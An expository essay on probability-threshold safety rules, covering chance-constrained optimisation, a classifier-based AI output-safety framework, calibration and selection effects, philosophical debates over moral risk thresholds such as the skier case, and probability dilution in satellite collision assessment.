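# Miscalibrated risk estimates and safety rules based on probability thresholds

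## Probability-threshold constraints and how their risk estimates go wrong

A probability-threshold constraint is a rule that permits an action only if its probability of causing harm is at most a fixed limit. Satellite operators, banks and electricity companies work with rules of this form, and researchers have begun to build them into robots and AI systems. The highest probability of harm that the rule permits is its risk limit, written ε. If p(a) stands for the true risk, the actual probability that action a causes harm, then the rule that its makers intend is

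p(a) ≤ ε.

Nobody can check this directly, because nobody observes p(a). Whoever enforces the rule has to compute a figure from past records, a simulation or a model, and compare that figure with the limit. With p̂(a), read "p-hat", for the estimated risk, the rule in force is

p̂(a) ≤ ε.

The difference between the estimated and true risk is often harmless. A 1% limit blocks an action whose true risk is 20% even if the estimate is only 10%. The rule fails when p̂(a) is below ε but p(a) is above it. The action is then allowed, and the person enforcing the rule sees no violation because they have only the estimate.

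### Where such rules come from

Moral philosophers arrive at threshold rules when they extend a flat prohibition, such as the one on killing innocent people, to acts that only might kill. Planners also use threshold rules, and Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, trace their method to a model for Standard Oil of New Jersey. The company had to decide how much heating oil to make and store before knowing how cold the winter would be. The planners first modeled the weather as an opponent in a game that could pick the worst outcome for the company within certain bounds, but this seemed too pessimistic. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but some winters would make this impossible, and it had already fallen short several times. The planners wanted a way to state a policy that would hold almost always.

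Their answer was the chance constraint, the form that a probability-threshold constraint takes in optimisation. Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, set out the method with an industrial example. In its standard modern form, which Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Predictive Programming for Chance Constrained Optimization*, state in an equivalent way, the problem is to

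minimise J(x) subject to Pr(f(x, Y) > 0) ≤ ε.

Here x is the decision (how much oil to store), J(x) is its cost, and Y is whatever the planner cannot control (the winter's demand). The function f is positive when something goes wrong, in this case when the oil runs out. A planner with several requirements can limit either the probability of violating each one separately or the probability of violating any of them. With a 1% limit on each of 100 independent requirements, the chance that at least one fails can still be as high as 63%.

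The 1972 definition assumes that the joint distribution of the random quantities is known, so p̂(a) equals p(a) and the intended rule is the one enforced. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) states explicitly that chance constraints are workable in machine learning when the user knows the distribution of future circumstances. A planner with decades of weather records may come reasonably close to knowing that distribution, but most users of AI systems are much further away.

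### A learned classifier as the source of the estimate

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, apply chance constraints to AI outputs. They define safety as keeping the probability of each kind of violation below a threshold the user chooses. For example, a user might require that a language model give harmful answers in fewer than 1% of cases. The framework is general, and they test it on a language model.

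A model with 1.3 billion parameters writes 16 candidate answers to a prompt, and a smaller model, the safety classifier, labels each one harmful or harmless. To turn these labels into a probability, the system runs the classifier on examples with known labels (688,908 in this experiment) and counts how often it labels harmful and harmless answers correctly. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine those counts with a prior, the user's own figure for how common harmful answers are, to estimate the probability that an answer labelled harmless is actually harmful. If the estimate is within the limit, the system returns one of the answers that passed. If no answer passes, it returns a stock refusal.

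The prior has a large influence. Suppose that the classifier wrongly labels 0.5% of harmful answers as harmless, and rightly labels 95% of harmless ones. If 10% of answers are harmful, the estimated risk of an answer labelled harmless is

(0.005 × 0.10) / (0.005 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 0.06%,

which satisfies a limit of 0.1%. If 20% of answers are harmful, perhaps because the users have become more hostile, the same formula gives 0.13%, and the same answers should fail. The classifier has not changed at all.

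To be cautious, Kim and colleagues compute an upper bound on the risk. The bound counts as errors both the test cases the classifier gets wrong and those it would get wrong after a small shift in its raw scores. Their proof that the bound holds assumes that the classifier treats similar inputs similarly and, as they acknowledge, that the test examples represent the real distribution well.

In the experiment, the rate of harmful answers stayed below the limits they set. But another language model, with 7 billion parameters and trained by earlier researchers on human judgements, supplied the labels for both the test data and the final evaluation. The experiment therefore shows that the system can keep harm within a limit as that model measures it, but not how often people would call the answers harmful. Their experiment with a simulated robot avoids this problem because the simulator determines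 what counts as a collision. There the framework's safest version had 3 collisions in 10 million actions, compared with 1,000 to 3,000 for a standard method that performed the task equally well.

### Calibration, kinds of uncertainty, and changed conditions

Probability estimates are calibrated when they match how often the events happen. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated at 30% if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Calibration is a property of a collection of estimates, so a single forecast of 30% is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated.

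Risk analysts also distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from random variation in the thing itself, such as the next roll of a fair die. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the die is loaded, and better data could reduce it. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise.

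In practice, aleatory and epistemic uncertainty occur together. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wind pressing on a building. The gusts are random, and the engineer's estimates of their statistics are also uncertain because they come from historical records. A single probability estimate can hide the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty. One failure in 100 trials and 1,000 failures in 100,000 trials both give p̂(a) = 1%, but a conventional 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 5.4% for the first and from about 0.94% to 1.06% for the second. A rule that compares p̂(a) with ε gives the same result in both cases.

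Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model was fitted or tested and those in which it is used. A braking model fitted only on data from dry roads will underestimate the risk of a collision on ice, no matter how much of that data there was. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) argues that when new obstacles or tasks appear, a safety classifier needs to be retrained on the new distribution before its guarantee applies again.

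### Why good average calibration is not enough

Even with a calibrated estimator, a threshold rule can allow actions that exceed its risk limit, because the limit applies to each action and calibration only to groups of them. Suppose the limit is 1% and 1,000 actions each have an estimated risk of 0.9%. If 900 of them have a true risk of 0.5% and the other 100 have a true risk of 4.5%, the expected number of harms is 4.5 + 4.5 = 9, which is 0.9% of 1,000, so the estimates are perfectly calibrated. All 1,000 actions pass, although 100 of them carry 4.5 times the permitted risk.

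A large error in a risk estimate can also matter less than a small one. If a rule forbids actions with a risk above 1%, estimating 20% when the true risk is 40% has no effect, because the action is forbidden either way, but estimating 0.8% when the true risk is 1.5% lets a forbidden action through. Errors that don't affect the rule's decisions dominate averages over all cases, and bad errors in rare situations barely change them. If an estimator gives 1% in a situation where the true risk is 50%, and that situation makes up one case in a thousand, the average error rises by only about 0.05 percentage points. When the harm in that situation is also severe, these rare cases are the ones the rule exists for.

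In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove a related point, that a limit on average loss can allow large losses on individual prompts. They study fine-tuning, in which a language model is trained further on new data and can become less likely to refuse harmful requests. Existing defences usually limit the average fall in the log-probability of the safe answer over a set of safety prompts. Suppose that the average fall may not exceed 0.05, and that a fall of more than 0.1 on any one prompt is unacceptable. A model with a fall of 0.12 on 40% of the prompts and none on the rest has an average fall of 0.048, so it passes. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the limit on the average with a chance constraint, which in their main experiments allows a fall of more than 0.1 on at most 5% of the prompts. This fixes the averaging problem, but the safety prompts may still not resemble the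 requests that the model will meet later.

### The selection effect

The errors described so far do not depend on the decision-maker. Searching for permitted actions adds another error, called the selection effect. The search tends to pick actions whose risk the estimates understate, even when every estimate is unbiased.

Suppose that a decision-maker has 100 candidate actions and a limit of 1%. Each action has a true risk of 3%, so the intended rule forbids all of them. The decision-maker does not know this, tests each action in 100 independent trials, and takes the share of failures as p̂(a). For any given action this estimate is unbiased: over many repetitions it would average 3%. An action passes if it shows no failure or one failure, and the probabilities are

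Pr(no failure) = 0.97^100 ≈ 0.048

Pr(one failure) = 100 × 0.03 × 0.97^99 ≈ 0.147.

Together they come to about 0.195, so about 19 of the 100 actions pass, and each has three times the permitted risk. The estimates for the actions that pass average about 0.76%, roughly a quarter of the true 3%. This happens even though the decision-maker made no arithmetic mistakes and hid no results. The rule rejected the other 81 or so actions, whose higher estimates would have brought the average back up to 3%.

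The chance that at least one forbidden action passes rises from 19.5% with one candidate to 89% with ten. The share of permitted actions that break the intended rule also depends on how many candidates are safe. If 10 of the 100 actions have a true risk of 0.5% and 90 have a true risk of 3%, about 9 of the safe ones pass along with 17 or 18 of the others, so roughly two in three permitted actions break the rule. More data helps a great deal in this example. With 1,000 trials per action, an action with a true risk of 3% has only about two chances in 100,000 of showing a failure rate of 1% or less, but nobody could run enough trials to enforce a limit of one in a million this way.

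Decision analysts know the same effect from choosing among options. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who always chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With ten options, it averages 1.54.

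*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, and a true value no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero.

The optimizer's curse is strongest when the options are equally good. It weakens as the options move apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. After a reader led them to an error in their simulation, they corrected the expected disappointment for three options spaced one standard deviation apart from 0.22 to 0.54 (*Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, 2007).

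The optimizer's curse affects threshold rules more than ordinary choices in one respect. A statistician's blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the option with the highest estimate may still be the best one to take, and that only the expectation is too optimistic. Under a threshold rule, however, the overly optimistic estimate makes the action permissible.

An ordinary safety margin removes only part of the problem. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) points out that selection can invalidate conventional confidence intervals as well as estimates. Suppose the decision-maker replaces p̂(a) with a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound, which comes down to 1% only after 299 trials without a failure. An action with a true risk of 3% now passes only about once in 9,000 attempts. But of 100 actions whose true risk is just over 1%, about five still pass,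 even though their true risk exceeds the bound.

Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior distribution for the true values and choosing by the result. This Bayesian remedy removes the curse if the prior is right, but Ben-Haim asks where the prior is to come from. Zhao and colleagues keep a second data set aside to check the chosen solution, because data that helped to choose a solution cannot be used to certify it. In the example, 100 fresh trials of each of the 19 permitted actions would show a failure rate of about 3%, which would reveal the mistake. If a decision-maker then kept only the actions that passed a second time, about four would remain, but this would be a new selection, so the second data set could not be used to certify them.

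New data from the old conditions cannot correct for distribution shift, and there may never be enough data on very rare harms. Three families of methods therefore change the test. Robust chance constraints require the limit to hold for every distribution in an ambiguity set, a set of distributions that the modeller considers plausible. They protect only if the real distribution is in the set. Imprecise probabilities replace the single number p̂(a) with an interval or a set of probabilities. A cautious rule can then compare the highest of them, the upper probability, with ε, provided that someone can say which probabilities belong in the set. Conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to set a margin that new errors stay within at a stated rate. It assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the past cases and the new one would not change their joint distribution.

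## The skier case: which probability a moral threshold applies to

Absolutist moral theories hold that certain kinds of act are wrong no matter how much good they would do. A common example is a ban on killing innocent people. The ban is clear when the agent knows whether her act would kill an innocent person, but it does not yet cover acts that only risk doing so.

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) describes a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him. He may be trying to kill them, or he may not know that anyone is below. On the moral theory the paper considers, it is right to kill a deliberate attacker to save his victims, but always wrong to kill someone who endangers others through no fault of his own. Someone deciding whether to shoot therefore needs a rule for what to do when the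 skier has some probability p of being innocent.

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) points out that many absolutists would let her shoot even an innocent skier. He prefers an example from criminal justice, where knowingly punishing the innocent is forbidden but no court is ever completely certain that a defendant is guilty. He considers three possible rules.

One rule forbids an act if there is any chance that it breaks the ban. Almost every act carries a tiny chance of this, so the rule would forbid almost everything, and courts could never punish anyone. Another rule forbids an act only if it is certain to break the ban. Agents are almost never certain, so the ban would hardly ever apply. If enough lives were at stake, the shooter would be allowed to kill a skier who was 99% likely to be innocent.

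That leaves a probability-threshold constraint. If p is above ε, the act is wrong whatever its benefits, but if p is not above ε, good enough consequences can justify it. But the choice of ε seems arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that it is hard to find a principled reason for a limit of 0.1% rather than 0.2%. A legislator can defend an arbitrary line as a convenience, but an absolutist uses it to separate acts that benefits can justify from acts that no benefit could.

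### Two permitted acts that make a forbidden pair

Jackson and Smith's main objection to thresholds, which philosophers call the agglomeration problem, concerns what happens when risks add up. Suppose ε is 10% and there are now two skiers on separate paths, each about to kill a different group of ten people. Each has an 8% probability of being innocent, independently of the other.

1. Shooting the skier on the left carries an 8% risk of killing an innocent person, so the rule permits it, whether or not the shooter also kills the one on the right.
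2. The same holds for the skier on the right.
3. The probability that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.92^2, or about 15.4%.
4. Shooting both carries a risk above 10%, so the rule forbids it.

The rule thus permits each shot but forbids taking both. This conflicts with a principle Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if it is appropriate to do A whether or not one does B, and appropriate to do B whether or not one does A, it is appropriate to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases where one act changes the effects of the other. For example, if cutting either the red or the blue wire defuses a bomb but cutting both sets it off, cutting the red wire is appropriate only if one does not cut the blue one. The two shots do not interact in this way, so the principle applies to them.

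The same arithmetic applies to any number of acts. If each of n independent acts has a risk of ε, then each is harmless with probability 1 − ε, all of them are harmless with probability (1 − ε)^n, and the probability of at least one harm is

1 − (1 − ε)^n.

If the acts are independent and each carries a risk of 1%, the total risk is 9.6% after ten acts, passes 50% at the 69th and reaches 99.996% after 1,000. If the acts are not independent, the total can be anywhere from ε, when the harms all happen together or not at all, to nε (or 100%, if that is lower), when no two of them can happen together. Underestimates also accumulate. If the agent puts each risk at 1% and it is really 3%, the total over ten independent acts is 26% instead of 9.6%.

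Applying the limit to the whole series of acts is an obvious repair, but Huemer replies that it would rule out criminal justice in any large society. Suppose the limit, ε, is 1%. Even if courts convict only when the probability of innocence is 0.001%, a thousandth of the limit, the probability of punishing at least one innocent person in a million convictions is above 99.99%. If the limit covers only each individual's own acts, the standard of proof depends on who sits on the jury. Under a 5% limit, a juror who had once convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need about 99% certainty the next time, while a new juror would need only 95%.

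### A separate limit for each person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) replied to Jackson and Smith that moral constraints protect people individually. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their view, the limit applies to the risk of wronging each particular person, not to the total risk of wronging somebody. Each of the two skiers faces an 8% risk of being killed while innocent, which is within the limit, so the shooter may kill both. A court system can also meet this standard even though it is nearly certain to punish some innocent people, because it exposes each innocent person to only a small risk.

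The agglomeration problem returns when two acts endanger the same person. Huemer grants that such cases are rarer and raises a different objection. In his example, a soldier in a just war, under a 10% limit, can end the war in any of three ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% probability of being a non-combatant. He can bomb a building with 500 people in it, with a 10% probability that they are all non-combatants and a 90% probability that they are all combatants. Or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. The person-by-person rule forbids only the shooting, because neither of the other acts gives anyone more than a 10% probability of being an innocent victim.

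A defender could add a second rule against acts that are certain to kill someone innocent, but would then have to explain why total risk matters at 100% and not at 99.9%. The person-by-person limit is important because it reflects what each individual can complain of, but it cannot be the only limit on risky acts.

### Tarsney's derivation of a threshold

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to avoid an arbitrary threshold by deriving one from stochastic dominance, a principle of rational choice. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. A ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. Both have a 50% chance of paying at least $1, but only the tails ticket can pay $2. Choosing a dominated option is hard to defend,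 whatever one's attitude to risk.

Tarsney applies this to someone who has tickets to a game this afternoon but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Let p be the probability that she made the promise. He assumes that breaking a promise is worse than any outcome in which no duty is at stake, and that keeping one is better than any such outcome. If she made no promise, she would enjoy the game more than painting. From worst to best, the probabilities of doing at least as well as each outcome are:

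| At least as good as | Help paint | Go to the game |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise | 1 | 1 |
| Painting, no promise made | 1 | 1 − p |
| Seeing the game, no promise made | p | 1 − p |
| Keeping a promise | p | 0 |

Painting is at least as likely as going to the game to reach every level only if p is at least 1 − p, or 50%. Going to the game is irrational if p is 50% or more, but stochastic dominance does not forbid it at 49%. Further uncertainty can lower the threshold. If her team has a one-in-three chance of losing, in which case she would rather have painted, the threshold falls to 40%.

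The derivation depends heavily on the assumption that keeping a promise is better than any outcome without a duty. If keeping it were worth no more than helping a friend unasked, painting could never be as good as an enjoyable game, and would not dominate for any p below 100%. Tarsney argues elsewhere that an agent with enough background uncertainty about the value of her options does not need both assumptions, and that the threshold can then be arbitrarily close to zero.

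A threshold of 50% is also far too high for serious wrongs. A judge should not sentence a defendant who is 49% likely to be innocent. Tarsney accepts this and presents stochastic dominance as a minimum standard, to which absolutists can add stricter rules. His argument therefore shows why a limit above 50% would be irrational in simple cases, but gives no reason to choose 1% over 2%.

Tarsney proposes handling agglomeration by applying the threshold to each choice separately. Shooting both skiers is then permissible because each shot is, whatever their combined risk. Jackson and Smith had anticipated this proposal with the case of a marksman who can kill both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney replies that the marksman still makes two choices if she could have shot the skiers separately. But if the only shot available would kill both, she makes one choice, with a risk of 15.4%, and the rule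 forbids it. Whether she may kill both with one bullet therefore depends on whether she could have used two, which Tarsney admits is very counterintuitive.

Lee-Stronach proves in *Morality, Uncertainty* that the difficulty is general. A rule that sets a fixed limit on an act's risk, regardless of the alternatives, cannot meet four conditions at once: give an answer in every case, permit some risks, forbid some acts that are not certain to be wrong, and treat morally equivalent acts alike. One solution he defends is to cap the value of good consequences when they compete with a constraint. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, saving lives can never be worth more than 100 units in total, and killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 1,000. Saving any number of lives then cannot justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but saving enough lives can justify a risk of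 up to 10%.

In this model, the threshold follows from the values themselves. The model also treats the two skiers consistently if every killing counts as equally bad. Two 8% risks then amount to 160 units of harm, more than any benefit could outweigh, so after shooting one skier she may not shoot the other. But this raises the same problem as Huemer's jurors, for whom the acceptable risk depends on what they have done before.

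Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, rejects the idea that we should make moral judgments by multiplying values by probabilities. He argues that prohibitions apply to intentional acts and that risk changes which act someone performs. Driving a truck across a field where children often play is wrong, even to bring food to a famine, but crossing the same field during the harvest, when a strictly enforced rule keeps the children out, may be required. This view doesn't require a numerical threshold. Tenenbaum still accepts that likelihood can determine whether an act is permissible, so a driver who is mistaken about where the children are can choose wrongly.

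### Credence, evidence and chance

The agglomeration argument works for any kind of probability, but anyone proposing a threshold rule must specify which kind it limits. It could be the agent's credence (her actual degree of belief), the credence that her evidence justifies (Huemer's reading), or objective chance (the probability an event has regardless of what anyone believes). Tarsney leaves open the choice between actual and justified credence.

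Objective chance fits the skier case badly. The skier's intention is already a fact, so the uncertainty about it is entirely epistemic, and the objective chance that he is innocent is either 0 or 1. The rule would then require the shooter to find out his intention and act on it, which she cannot do. Limiting objective chance makes more sense when the harm depends on a random process, such as a gust of wind that might carry the bullet into a bystander.

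The choice matters most for an agent whose credences are too low. Suppose that ε is 5% and the shooter shoots 100 skiers. Each time, her credence that the skier is innocent is 2%, but her evidence justifies 30%, and about 30 of the 100 are innocent. If the rule limits her credence, she never breaks it, even though she kills about 30 innocent people when she expected to kill two. If it limits the credence that her evidence justifies, she breaks it all 100 times while believing that she is keeping it. If it limits objective chance, she breaks it with the 30 or so innocent skiers and keeps it with the others by luck.

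A limit on credence is the easiest to follow and gives the least protection, because the agent can satisfy it by being overconfident. A limit on justified credence protects people from her errors of reasoning but not from misleading evidence. If her evidence supports only a range of credences, the rule must also specify which end of the range counts.

### Whether the agent must inquire first

None of these readings settles whether the shooter should find out more before she acts. Suppose that p is 8%, the limit is 10%, and she has binoculars that would reveal the skier's intention. The rule permits her to shoot without looking. If she looks, there is an 8% chance that she will learn he is innocent, in which case the rule forbids the shot and ten people die. Shooting without looking kills one person, while looking first leads to an average of 0.92 × 1 + 0.08 × 10 = 1.72 deaths. If she wants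 to save as many people as possible, she therefore has a reason not to look.

An absolutist will want her to look, since looking removes the risk of killing someone innocent, but the threshold alone does not require it without a separate duty to inquire. Alternatively, the threshold could apply to the probability based on all the evidence available to her, including what she would see through the binoculars. The absolutist would then have to specify how hard evidence can be to obtain and still count as available, because a week's investigation is useless when the avalanche is seconds away.

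Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, face a related problem. Christopher Jay objects that, on one version of their view, whether an act is permissible could depend on an arbitrary choice of which possible results to investigate. Forschler (2022) replies that this is harmless, because it may follow from the best strategy for an agent with limited knowledge and abilities. The reply is less convincing for a threshold rule, since an agent may decline to investigate precisely because the rule might then forbid what she wants to do.

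### When the analysis itself may be wrong

An agent can also inquire carefully, obtain a very low figure from experts, and still use a probability that is too low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that when a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, this is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then the probability that matters is

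P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose that the stated risk is 10^-9, that there is a 10^-3 chance that the analysis is flawed, and that the risk is 10^-4 if it is. Then

P(X) = 10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-4 × 10^-3 ≈ 1.01 × 10^-7.

The full probability is about 100 times the stated risk, and 99% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If ε were 10^-8, the stated risk would be well below the threshold, but the full probability would be ten times above it. A more precise calculation would not help, because even if the stated risk were zero, the full probability would still be about 10^-7. If the threshold limits justified credence, it applies to this full probability.

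Ord and colleagues give reasons to think that a 10^-3 chance of a flaw is optimistic. An earlier statistical study estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all received the same scrutiny as papers in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff miscalculate doses in about 1% to 2% of cases. Risk analysts are probably more careful, but Ord and colleagues consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake per simple calculation a reasonable estimate. An analysis also depends on its underlying theory and the model built from it. If the theory, model and calculations each have a 99.9% chance of being adequate given the others, the chance of a flaw is about 0.3%.

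The risk of catastrophe if the analysis is flawed is much harder to estimate. In their example, Ord and colleagues set it at 10^-3, which gives a total just over one in a million. Someone who thinks the catastrophe would be just as unlikely if the analysis were wrong could set it at 10^-9, and the total would not change. The argument therefore shows that a very low total depends on a claim about how likely the catastrophe would be if the analysis were wrong, and that this claim needs support from outside the analysis, but it does not show how large the risk is.

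Ord and colleagues argue that a flaw in an extremely low risk estimate is more likely to mean that the risk is higher than stated, because almost any other value is higher. For a stated risk of 10%, correcting for possible flaws would usually make a negligible difference.

The argument is strongest against figures like the one given for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists have not published a probability that the collider would create a black hole that destroys the Earth, but one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 at a conference. If the analysis has a 10^-3 chance of being flawed, the total risk can be that low only if the risk given a flaw is below 10^-37. It is hard to justify such a figure once the physics behind the analysis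 is in doubt. Ord and colleagues conclude that the risks are larger than the official estimates, though they could still be very small.

Ord and colleagues say that independent arguments reduce the problem that any analysis might be flawed, which could otherwise mean that no risk ever counts as low enough. If a second analysis also gives 10^-9 and has an independent 10^-3 chance of a flaw, the probability that both are flawed is only 10^-6. If the risk is still 10^-4 when both are flawed, the total is about 1.1 × 10^-9, well within a limit of 10^-8. However, two teams that rely on the same theory or data are not independent in this sense, and a mistake in what they share would make both figures too low.

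## Satellite collision avoidance: poor data that lowers the computed risk

Satellite operators apply a probability-threshold constraint when another object is due to pass close to one of their spacecraft. They compute the probability of a collision and change the spacecraft's orbit if that probability exceeds a limit, commonly 1 in 10,000. In the earlier notation, a is staying on course, p̂(a) is the computed probability, and ε is the limit, here 10^-4.

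Beyond a certain point, worse data lower the computed collision probability, p̂(a). The result can therefore be misleadingly low even when the analysts have made no mistake and know that their data are poor.

### How operators compute the probability

Operators call a predicted close approach a conjunction. Radars and telescopes measure where each object is, with some error, and software uses the measurements to estimate its orbit and predict its position at closest approach. Each prediction comes with a covariance matrix, which describes how large the errors are likely to be in each direction. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) reports that these errors are usually hundreds of metres, and can reach kilometres when the conjunction is more than a week away.

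The standard calculation has four steps.

1. The analyst subtracts one predicted position from the other to get the estimated displacement between the objects, and combines their covariance matrices.
2. The objects pass each other very fast and in almost straight lines, so whether they collide depends only on their displacement in the plane perpendicular to their relative velocity. The analyst projects everything onto that plane.
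3. The analyst treats each object as a sphere and adds the two radii to get the combined radius R. The objects collide if their true displacement in the plane is shorter than R.
4. The analyst centres a two-dimensional normal distribution on the estimated displacement and works out how much of it lies within a distance R of zero.

Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, trace this method to work for the Space Shuttle in 1992. NASA analysts typically discover a conjunction seven days ahead and update the probability three times a day. The operator usually has to commit to a manoeuvre about two days before closest approach.

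### Probability dilution

Suppose that the errors are equally large in every direction, with standard deviation S. The computed probability is highest when the estimated displacement is zero, because the peak of the normal distribution is then at the centre of the collision disc. Integrating over the disc in that case gives

∫₀^R (r/S²) exp(−r²/2S²) dr = 1 − exp(−R²/2S²).

No tracking data can produce a higher figure than this. When S is ten times R, the maximum is 0.5%, so the analyst will always be at least 99.5% confident that the objects will miss each other, even if they are on course to collide. When S is more than about 71 times R, the computed probability can never reach the limit of 10^-4. For two objects with a combined radius of 10 metres, this happens once S exceeds about 710 metres.

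Aerospace engineers call this effect probability dilution. The table shows it for two objects with a combined radius of 10 metres and an estimated miss distance of 50 metres.

| Position uncertainty S | Computed probability | Manoeuvre at a limit of 10^-4? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.0013% | No |
| 35 m | 1.5% | Yes |
| 200 m | 0.12% | Yes |
| 1,600 m | 0.002% | No |

The computed collision probability is low when the uncertainty is 10 metres, and the data give good evidence that the objects will miss. It is nearly as low when the uncertainty is 1,600 metres, so the rule leads to the same decision, even though the data then give almost no evidence about whether they will miss. The probability peaks at an uncertainty of about 35 metres, and operators call the range above that the dilution region.

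Balch and colleagues point out that dilution also occurs when the errors are not circular or normally distributed. A collision requires the displacement to fall in a region of fixed size. As the uncertainty grows, the distribution spreads over a larger area, and eventually less of it falls in that region.

### How often the limit catches a real collision

The share of real collisions that a limit would catch can be worked out from the same model. If R is much smaller than S and the estimated miss distance is D, the computed probability is approximately

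(R²/2S²) × exp(−D²/2S²).

When two objects are heading for a head-on collision, the true displacement is zero, and D consists entirely of error. The quantity exp(−D²/2S²) is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The computed probability exceeds ε if this quantity exceeds 2εS²/R², so the chance that the rule flags the collision is

1 − 2εS²/R²,

or zero if this is negative. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, use a more general version of this formula that allows for unequal errors.

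When Balch and colleagues wrote, NASA's conjunction assessment programme ignored conjunctions with a computed probability below 10^-7 and treated those above 4.4 × 10^-4 as high risk. They calculated that the upper limit would flag a head-on collision 91.2% of the time when S/R, the ratio of the uncertainty to the combined radius, is 10, and 64.8% of the time when it is 20. Above about 33.7, it would never flag one. If the combined radius is 5 metres, the operator could not recognise a collision as high risk until the uncertainty fell below about 170 metres.

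An operator can detect more collisions by using a lower limit. With ε at 10^-4, the formula gives a detection rate of 98% when S/R is 10, 92% when it is 20 and 50% when it is 50. But the rate still depends on data quality, so two operators who use the same limit can have very different protection. To hold the rate constant, an operator would need a separate limit for each conjunction.

Morris and colleagues averaged the detection rate over the conjunctions of each of three spacecraft between 2021 and 2024, using the 10^-4 limit and a decision one day before closest approach. The average was 71% for the Earth-observing satellite Terra, 70% for the weather satellite NOAA 20 and 39% for the Fermi gamma-ray telescope. These figures assume that the stated errors are accurate and cover only objects already in the tracking catalogue.

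### The Bayesian answer

Bayesian statisticians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief, can reply that a low probability is correct when so little is known. Hejduk and colleagues illustrate this with two cars in a large car park. Someone who knows only that both cars are there should think it unlikely that they are side by side, because there are many more ways for them to be apart. This belief is reasonable even though nobody has any evidence that the cars are apart, and better information might show that they are side by side.

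Balch and colleagues object that this treats epistemic uncertainty as if it were aleatory. They imagine a satellite that is certainly on a collision course and whose only way to move is a faulty thruster that fires in a random direction. A larger random push makes a collision less likely because it moves the satellite. Recomputing its orbit from worse data does not, because the satellite stays on the same path.

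A Bayesian can accept all this, since the claim was about what to believe, not what keeps satellites safe. The deeper disagreement is about which error rate the rule should control. Suppose a million conjunctions all have an S/R of 100 and a computed probability close to the maximum for that ratio, 1 in 20,000. If these probabilities are calibrated, about 50 of the conjunctions will end in a collision. All the probabilities fall below the 10^-4 limit, so the rule triggers no warnings and prevents none of the 50 collisions, even though every estimate was correct. The Bayesian calculation gives the probability of a collision given the data. An operator who wants to know how many collisions the rule will catch needs the probability of a warning given a collision, which is zero in this example.

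### The uniform prior

The Bayesian answer also depends on whether the probabilities are calibrated. Morris and colleagues explain that tracking errors determine how likely each estimated displacement ŷ is if the true displacement is y. A collision probability requires the reverse, how likely each true displacement is given the estimate. Bayes' rule connects the two:

f(y | ŷ) = f(ŷ | y) f(y) / ∫ f(ŷ | y) f(y) dy.

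f(y) is the prior, which describes how likely each true displacement was before anyone tracked the objects. If it is uniform over the plane, it cancels. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, swapping the estimated and true displacements makes no difference, and the result is the standard calculation. Elkantassi and Davison (2021) pointed out in *Space Oddity?* that analysts had been assuming this uniform prior without saying so.

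A uniform prior gives equal probability to equal areas of the plane, so a miss within 100 metres is four times as likely as one within 50 metres. Over an infinite plane it is not a proper probability distribution, because its total probability would be infinite. Cutting it off at some large distance solves this with little effect on the result, but the distance is arbitrary.

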